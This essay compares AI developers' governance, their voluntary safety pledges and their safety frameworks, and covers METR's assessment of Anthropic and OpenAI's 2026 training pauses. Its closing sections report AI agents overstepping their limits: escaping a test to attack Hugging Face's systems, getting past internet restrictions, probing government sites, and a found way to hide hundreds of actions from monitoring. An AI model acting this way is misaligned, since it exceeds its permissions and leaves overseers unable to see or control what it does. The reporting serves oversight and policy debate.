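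DeepSeek and Alibaba are also ordinary for-profit companies, and neither has published a governance structure for AI safety. But they answer to a government with extensive powers. Chinese companies must register certain algorithms and assess the security of AI services before launching them. Regulators can suspend a service, revoke a licence or impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. By the definition used here, Chinese companies may therefore be more accountable than some American developers. However, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most extreme risks from advanced AI, so these powers may do little to make a company hold back a dangerous model.

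### What an outside evaluator saw at Anthropic

Most of the evidence in both indexes comes from the companies themselves. METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, has had more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not take part. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

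METR has also disagreed publicly with a company that cooperated with it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too vague to show much about the overall risk.

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff looked more deeply into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They saw data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models, and interviewed employees. METR published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

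METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because they had put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

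METR compared the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this without access to internal data.

But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR said the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. This is a serious limitation because METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

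Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Coe and Vaynman described a similar problem with arms inspectors. Anthropic has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of disclosure, and only people who have seen the evidence can judge whether it did.

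Rivals learned from METR's redacted report that Anthropic was speeding up, which could encourage them to speed up too, but the redactions kept them from judging how long the speedup would last. The report revealed more than a verdict on compliance would have because METR was measuring the pace of research.

The assessment also shows how far a developer's internal work can be ahead of its public products. The models behind the speed-up were unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training one of them in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rivals watching only public releases would therefore have been at least three months behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secret cheating is possible because of the lag between building and deploying an AI model. Anthropic is one of the more open developers, so the lag at a closed one could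 be longer.

METR has some independence from the companies it studies because it relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models for evaluations and research. But it has little power over them. Anthropic invited METR in, and METR could publish conclusions that embarrassed the company but couldn't order it to change anything, so the assessment provided deep transparency with little accountability. This assessment was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit as part of its proposals for pacing.

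### A rough grouping

The gaps in the overall scores suggest three groups, which the legal structures and METR's access broadly support.

| Group | Developers | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| More open and overseen | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Fuller disclosure and safety frameworks, access for METR; special control structures at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| In between | Meta | Published framework and access for METR, but founder control and a poor record on dissent |
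| Less open and overseen | SpaceXAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Little disclosure, no clear body that can stop a project |

Of the 21 possible pairs, three are within the top group, three are within the bottom group, nine include one developer from each group, and six involve Meta. The first three developers are "well governed" only relative to the others, since the best overall grade is a C+. Google DeepMind's place in the top group is also less certain for oversight than for transparency, because its C− for governance is closer to Meta's D+ than to Anthropic's B.

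The grouping depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them, and that it can't verify most of what companies report. It gave 0 points where it found no information about a reporting policy, so a careful but secretive developer would end up in the bottom group. That is reasonable if rivals need to see restraint before they return it, but it makes the grouping a weaker measure of the developer's own restraint.

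The order of the companies also depends on the date of the ranking. In December, SpaceXAI ranked ahead of Meta. The July index uses evidence only up to early June, three months before Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. The companies' responses to that call therefore can't have improved their grades, which removes one way of confusing cause and effect.

Earlier cooperation could still have affected the grades. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing fall under voluntary cooperation, such as signing the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 or answering the institute's questionnaire. Reviewers also marked companies down for weakening their promises to pause. If developers with better grades turn out to cooperate more or show more restraint, that is partly because the graders counted cooperation and restraint. Scores for keeping the 2023 White House pledges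 have the same problem.

The governance grades avoid most of this circularity because they cover only legal structure and the treatment of employees who raise concerns. The top four developers rank in the same order on these grades, and the other three are still at the bottom, so the grouping doesn't depend on counting pledges.

All the companies in the top group are American-owned, and two of the three in the bottom group are Chinese, so the effects of nationality on how developers treat each other could easily be mistaken for those of governance. SpaceXAI, the third company in the bottom group, is American, which makes it especially useful for separating the two. Poor governance may be the reason if the leading developers keep SpaceXAI at a distance as they do DeepSeek and Alibaba, but nationality is the better explanation if they work with it as readily as with each other.

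## Joint pledges from 2023 to 2025 and who kept them

Between 2023 and 2025, leading AI developers signed three sets of safety commitments and founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Of the seven developers compared here, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took part in all four, while Alibaba and DeepSeek took part in none.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 |
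|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind (through Google) | Signed | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Joined in 2024 | Signed | Refused |
| SpaceXAI | No | No | Signed | Safety chapter only |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No public position |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No public position |

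This order resembles the ranking by governance, partly because the Future of Life Institute counts the Seoul and EU signatures in its grades. Nationality also affects the order, since nearly all the White House signatories were American. Whether companies kept their promises is a better test than whether they signed.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed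 in July 2024.

Nobody monitored these promises, and breaking them carried no penalty. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so the companies could keep selling their existing models without doing anything new.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum develops safety practices, supports research and helps members share information, including under a 2025 agreement on certain serious threats. According to its *Our mission*, member companies fund it and their representatives sit on its board. That makes it more like the chemical industry's trade association than FINRA, which has legal powers over brokers.

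However, the Forum is more selective than the chemical association was. An applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also lists "a proven commitment to AI safety" as a criterion. If its members behave better than other companies, they may have done so before they joined.

The Seoul commitments came closest to a promise of restraint. In May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Four more companies signed later. Nine of the 20 were from outside the United States:

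- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, from China
- G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates
- Naver and Samsung, from South Korea
- Cohere, from Canada
- Mistral, from France

Each company had to state in its framework what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below that level (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). This is a promise of unilateral restraint, but each company chose its own threshold, and the governments had no way to punish a breach.

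Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for companies to meet the duties that the AI Act imposes on providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show by other means that it does. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers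 in August 2026, including demanding access to a model or having it recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. According to Euronews (2025), Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. SpaceXAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral signed the whole code but ranked last in the Future of Life Institute's safety index a year later. In this case, Meta, a Forum member, promised less about safety than two companies outside the Forum.

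### Who kept the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only when it provided enough evidence. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76 percent of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

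The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. If membership had nothing to do with scores, the chance of the six members taking the top six places would be 1 in 8,008.

Amazon and Meta scored lowest among Forum members, each meeting 20 of the 30 indicators, or 66.7 percent. The "at least 60%" in the paper's introduction therefore understates the members' minimum. IBM had the highest score outside the Forum, at 53.3 percent.

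The full results also show where the gap comes from. This table gives the share of indicators that each group met.

| Commitment | Indicators | Forum members | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | 3 | 67% | 17% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 83% | 35% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 44% | 10% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 75% | 10% |
| Labelling AI-made content | 4 | 100% | 88% |
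| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 75% | 43% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 50% | 27% |
| All commitments | 30 | 74% | 41% |

The members did better on every commitment, but some points mean little. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling them, which gave Anthropic four of its 24 points. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

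Protecting model weights was the weakest area. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Meta met none. The 10 percent score for companies outside the Forum comes entirely from Palantir, which the paper gives full marks in its table and zero in its text. A company might also have good security but prefer not to describe it, since doing so could help thieves.

### Why Forum members scored higher

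Forum membership earned companies some points directly. Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence for two of the four information-sharing indicators, which were whether a company shared information with other companies and whether it belonged to a body that shares information about risks. Excluding all four indicators, members average 73.1 percent and other companies 41.5 percent, so the gap shrinks only from 33.8 points to 31.5. Also excluding the four labelling indicators widens it to 35 points, because almost every company got full marks on those.

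The date of signing is harder to separate from Forum membership. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent, but six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum. The seventh, a start-up called Inflection, met only 11 indicators, or 37 percent. This suggests that signing early didn't make much difference by itself, though one company is too few to be sure.

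Scores had little to do with company size. Apple and Nvidia, two of the largest companies in the world, scored 13 and 50 percent, while the far smaller OpenAI and Anthropic came first and second.

The type of business probably matters more. Palantir and Salesforce mainly sell software to other organisations, and Scale AI supplies training data, so they had less reason to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. This may be why the gap is so wide on testing. It can't be the whole explanation, because Cohere and Stability AI are mainly model developers and still met only 13 and 11 indicators. But neither had models as capable as those of the Forum's members. Companies with the most capable models attract the most attention from governments, journalists and researchers, so they have more reason to publish safety tests.

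The Forum may have helped too. It has published technical reports meant partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Its four founders averaged 78 percent, compared with 67 percent for Amazon and Meta, which had been members for only about seven months when the evidence was collected. But the founders may have cared more about safety from the start. King and Lenox followed chemical plants for a decade, but Wang and colleagues scored each AI company only once, so their results can't show that any company improved after joining the Forum.

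### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI published its own that December, so the Seoul commitments of May 2024 can't have prompted either one. Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the summit. By September 2024, only one more company, a start-up called Magic, had published one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024).

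The deadline was February 10, 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, SpaceXAI and Mistral, had not publicly met every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic's B− was the best grade. The group judged the content of the documents as well as whether they existed, and it found the risk thresholds vague even at companies that had published on time.

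Counting only whether companies published a framework gives a better result. Soon after the deadline, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that ten companies, including all six Forum members, had published one and that SpaceXAI had published a draft. Nvidia published its framework later in 2025 and SpaceXAI finished its own that August, bringing the total to 12 of 20 by December. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six, including all three Chinese signatories, had published nothing that METR counted.

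All six Forum members therefore published, compared with six of the 14 other signatories. Nationality accounts for much of this difference.

| Seoul signatories | Number | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American, in the Forum | 6 | 6 |
| American, outside the Forum | 5 | 3 |
| Not American | 9 | 3 |

Among the American signatories, all six Forum members published, compared with three of the five non-members. If publishing were unrelated to membership, all six members would still be among the nine companies that published about 18 percent of the time. The Seoul record is therefore much weaker evidence for an effect of membership than the White House scores.

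Publication is also little evidence of a framework's quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the 12 published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies could have scored much higher by copying their peers, because a framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent.

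Forum members averaged 24 percent in this comparison, and the other six companies averaged 14 percent. G42 scored higher than four of the six members, but the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework. SpaceXAI scored 16 percent on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, while Google DeepMind scored only 12 percent. Google DeepMind is therefore counted among the better-governed developers mostly for reasons other than what its framework says about oversight. The scores are based on documents from 2025, so they do not reflect Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

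SpaceXAI published a framework without accepting much of a limit. Çelebi (2025) reported that its February 2025 draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development". The company then missed its May deadline for a final version. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, according to Stelling and colleagues. In August it published the final version without those thresholds.

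The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not published the safety frameworks they had promised. By then, Z.ai's chief executive had signed an open letter calling for a much bigger step, a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

Later frameworks will be weaker evidence of American companies' willingness to keep promises, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It remains unclear what counts as a violation, and vague wording makes one harder to prove.

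### Disclosure or restraint

Forum members have kept more of their disclosure promises, but their records differ. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each submitted a detailed report on their safety practices to a voluntary scheme set up by the G7 group of rich democracies, while Meta has not. This difference fits the governance ranking better than Forum membership, although the institute also counted these reports in its grades.

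The evidence on restraint is much thinner. None of the 30 White House indicators measures whether a company delayed or withheld a model. The closest one is whether a company gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google, among the six Forum members, and Inflection, among the ten non-members, got that point, so the two groups hardly differed.

Safety frameworks come closer to restraint, because a company can use them to state when it would stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which companies' frameworks did this as of the end of 2025.

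| | Forum members | Other publishers |
|---|---|---|
| States when it would halt a release | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| States when it would halt development | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Amazon was the only member that set no conditions for halting development. The other members' conditions are only written promises, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps such as a pause. By July 2026, four of the six members had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. So the companies with the best record of disclosure were also backing away from the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. A company that never made such a promise couldn't weaken it, so this doesn't show that Forum members were less careful than others.

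The frameworks also let companies lower their standards together. Several measure a model's risk against what competitors' models already make possible, so if one company releases a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards across the industry could weaken step by step without any company breaking its own rules.

These pledges can't show whether well-governed developers treat each other differently from other developers, because the companies made them to governments and the public, and each pledge applied the same way whether the nearest rival was Anthropic or DeepSeek. A company keeping its word would therefore best fit the own-governance hypothesis. Testing the joint-governance hypothesis requires a promise that depends on who the rival is and what it does, and companies began to write such conditions into their own safety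 policies.

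## Promises of restraint in companies' own safety policies

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise doesn't apply to reckless rivals, and the charter doesn't specify who would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious.

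Newer documents deal mostly with reckless rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI won't release a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires such safeguards for a model with Critical capability even during development. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

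Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It says protections help society much less if only one developer adopts them, so the company's adoption may depend on what others do. Meta's framework from the same month promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if Meta couldn't reduce the risk. That limit might not apply if a rival's model already made the same attack possible. SpaceXAI's framework of August 2025 set a few numerical limits that apply whatever rivals do, such as requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous requests in tests.

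Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, contains the most detailed promises about competitors. The two promises that could require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has probably helped double the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

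| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises for a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can make such an argument | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs |
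| Neither | No promise to delay |

One competitor that is close behind and reckless, or too secretive for Anthropic to judge, is enough to put Anthropic in the last row. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to. Its third promise, which covers all its models, is to try to match any much better protection a competitor has introduced if it could do so at similar or lower cost, which doesn't necessarily involve a delay.

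METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's Ajeya Cotra then wrote in November 2026 that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Whether Anthropic is now committed to a delay depends mainly on what it knows about its rivals.

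### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause alone

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was much stricter. Williams and Freund explain that the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind.

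That promise always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later.

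Anthropic also weakened a smaller promise. In 2023 it had committed to defining its fourth safety level, including the warning signs it would test for, before it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus with third-level protections but without the detailed tests for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a later revision had replaced the 2023 policy.

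On February 24, 2026, Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy removed the promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise in anticipation of it.

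In announcing Version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. It could no longer determine clearly from its tests when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the protections that the higher levels seemed to require were also beyond any single company, and the research organisation RAND had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

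Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

In the same announcement, Anthropic credited its first framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. If so, unilateral promises can influence rivals. But a company gives up much less by writing a framework than by pausing, so this is little evidence of whether they would have paused if Anthropic had.

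Critics objected most to the broken trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the company with announcing the change before it had to act on the old promise, but argues that people had made decisions relying on that promise. He expects the reversal to make agreements between developers, and with governments, harder to reach. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression that it had made a commitment it could not back out of. In the discussion of his defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was such a commitment.

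In a follow-up post on the details of the new policy, thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy. Wildeford would conclude that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if, even while it is ahead, the company doesn't follow the rules it recommends to the whole industry.

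Anthropic has a good argument against promising a long pause that rivals would ignore. The argument is weaker for a short pause, during which a leading company would lose little influence, but Version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped the promise for both. The critics are right about trust, even if the new policy is wiser than the old one. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them between late February and early July 2026. Most of those changes were small, but a rival deciding whether to slow down has to consider that Anthropic's board can change the terms after the rival has already lost time.

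### Conduct, capability and governance

These clauses depend on what a rival can do and how safely it does it. None of them requires the rival to have an independent board, outside regulators or protection for employees who report dangers.

| Clause | What matters about the rival | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Its values, its attention to safety and how close it is to general AI | Stop competing and help |
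| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Whether it has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Whether it adopts similar protections | May not adopt its own |
| Meta's framework, 2025 | What its models already make possible | May continue despite a danger |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Its capability, its safety measures and the evidence for them | Must delay in two situations |

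OpenAI's charter comes closest to the joint-governance hypothesis, because a company's values depend partly on how it is run. Anthropic's policy supports the part of the hypothesis that concerns transparency. Anthropic hopes that other developers will "invest in legible demonstrations" that they take safety seriously, and its second promise to delay requires strong evidence. A company could meet that condition by publishing enough about its safety measures, even if its board were weak, but it could not do so by having a powerful board and publishing nothing. A strong board might make the published evidence easier to believe.

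Anthropic's promises also can't produce different restraint towards different rivals. Suppose it had strong evidence that OpenAI was safe and no evidence about DeepSeek, and that both would soon have highly capable models. Anthropic couldn't delay its next model to show restraint towards OpenAI while still racing DeepSeek, because the same training run competes with both. The policy refers to all such competitors, so DeepSeek's secrecy would release Anthropic from any promise to match OpenAI. Joint governance predicts that restraint will differ between pairs of developers, but a promise about training runs can't show that difference unless the closed rivals are too far behind to matter.

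A developer's own governance can make it harder for managers to use rivals as an excuse for going ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a Risk Report justifies going ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals already create much of the danger, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. At OpenAI, managers can overrule the Safety Advisory Group when deciding which safeguards to require.

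### Who has to prove what

A promise to keep safeguards only if rivals do the same can make restraint last, since each developer knows that the others will drop their safeguards if it drops its own. It can also give every developer an excuse to drop them, because each can point to a less careful rival. The outcome depends largely on what a developer must do when it isn't sure how careful its rivals are.

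OpenAI's 2025 clause keeps safeguards in place until the company confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so they stay if the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's second promise requires the company to delay only if it has strong evidence that its competitors are safe, so it may continue if the evidence is unclear. Two careful developers that both followed Anthropic's rule might each be willing to wait for the other's safety measures and still race, because neither could give the other strong enough evidence of its own safety. They would resemble the programs that cooperate only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate.

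OpenAI's clause has a different weakness, which is that the least careful developer determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. Suppose safeguards rate 10 at two careful companies and 3 at a third. If the third releases a dangerous model, each careful company may lower its safeguards to just above 3, since it must stay more protective than the third. If the third later drops to 1, the others may lower theirs again. The clause also requires that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This should slow the decline, but the company that wants to make the change also judges whether it meets the requirement.

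Common standards would make it easier to judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. OpenAI has promised to develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers "with or without government support". Outside inspectors could then apply the same test to every company, so a developer would no longer have to guess how strong its rivals' safeguards are or decide for itself whether their conduct had released it from its promise.

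### What the companies held back in 2026

Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause even if rivals did not, Anthropic restricted access to its most capable model without any rival doing so first. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and the main aim was to let these organisations fix their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale or set a date for doing so. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision.

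*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei later named the Mythos delay as one of several costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who had listed contrary examples, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Version 3.0 itself. Restricting a model's release doesn't slow development of the next one, and the developer can still use the restricted model in its own research. The week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI took a similar precaution by limiting its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users, which wasn't a slowdown in development either.

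OpenAI went further in the summer, pausing some of its training. Its models had broken out of a test in July and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much other work with Astra. New monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20 percent.

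Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development for safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company planned to release it. In announcing the pause, OpenAI did not invoke the framework's exception for cases where rivals release dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Altman said in August that the pause would affect later releases, not the next one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026).

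Outsiders also could not verify why OpenAI had paused. Liu (2026), in Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported suspicions that companies could use safety to explain away training runs that were going badly. OpenAI was under commercial pressure. Its revenue had grown 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and OpenAI's operating loss had risen to $12.3 billion. Commercial pressure gives a company more to lose from a real pause but also more reason to hide a technical failure, so these figures don't show why OpenAI paused.

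OpenAI's rivals did not pause with it in August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's decision with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic said that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic was the best-governed of OpenAI's rivals, and Liu notes that it had disclosed three similar incidents in July. Britain's AI Security Institute had also reported unauthorised actions by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The joint-governance hypothesis predicts that Anthropic would show at least some restraint in return. Anthropic may have thought that its own safeguards were good enough, in which case each company was responding to its own risks, as the own-governance hypothesis predicts.

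The second pause was shorter but covered more. From late September until October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using tools with them, after an AI agent in a training run had got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI also abandoned training of the model involved, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In statements that did not mention competitors, the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again, as Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reported.

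OpenAI used the time to cut its training systems off from the internet and have teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found flaws the company hadn't known about, which it fixed before restarting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on October 22 that they had earlier found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had closed the gaps in the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. Rivals therefore knew that OpenAI had stopped, but had less reason to be sure that it had restarted safely.

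By the time of this pause, Altman and Amodei were both calling for an industry-wide slowdown, which makes it harder to treat OpenAI's decision as independent of its rivals. Even so, there is little sign that Anthropic slowed its work while OpenAI was stopped. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up covers a longer period, so a brief slowdown might not show in it, but Anthropic announced no matching pause.

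OpenAI also held back a finished model, giving up income from it as Anthropic had with Mythos. On September 28 it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI worried that it would also do things nobody had authorised, according to The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*.

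These decisions have since become general rules. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI conducts frontier training without live internet access and accepts that the requirements slow its releases. The reviews concern OpenAI's own models and safeguards, so a rival's progress wouldn't by itself allow a model to pass.

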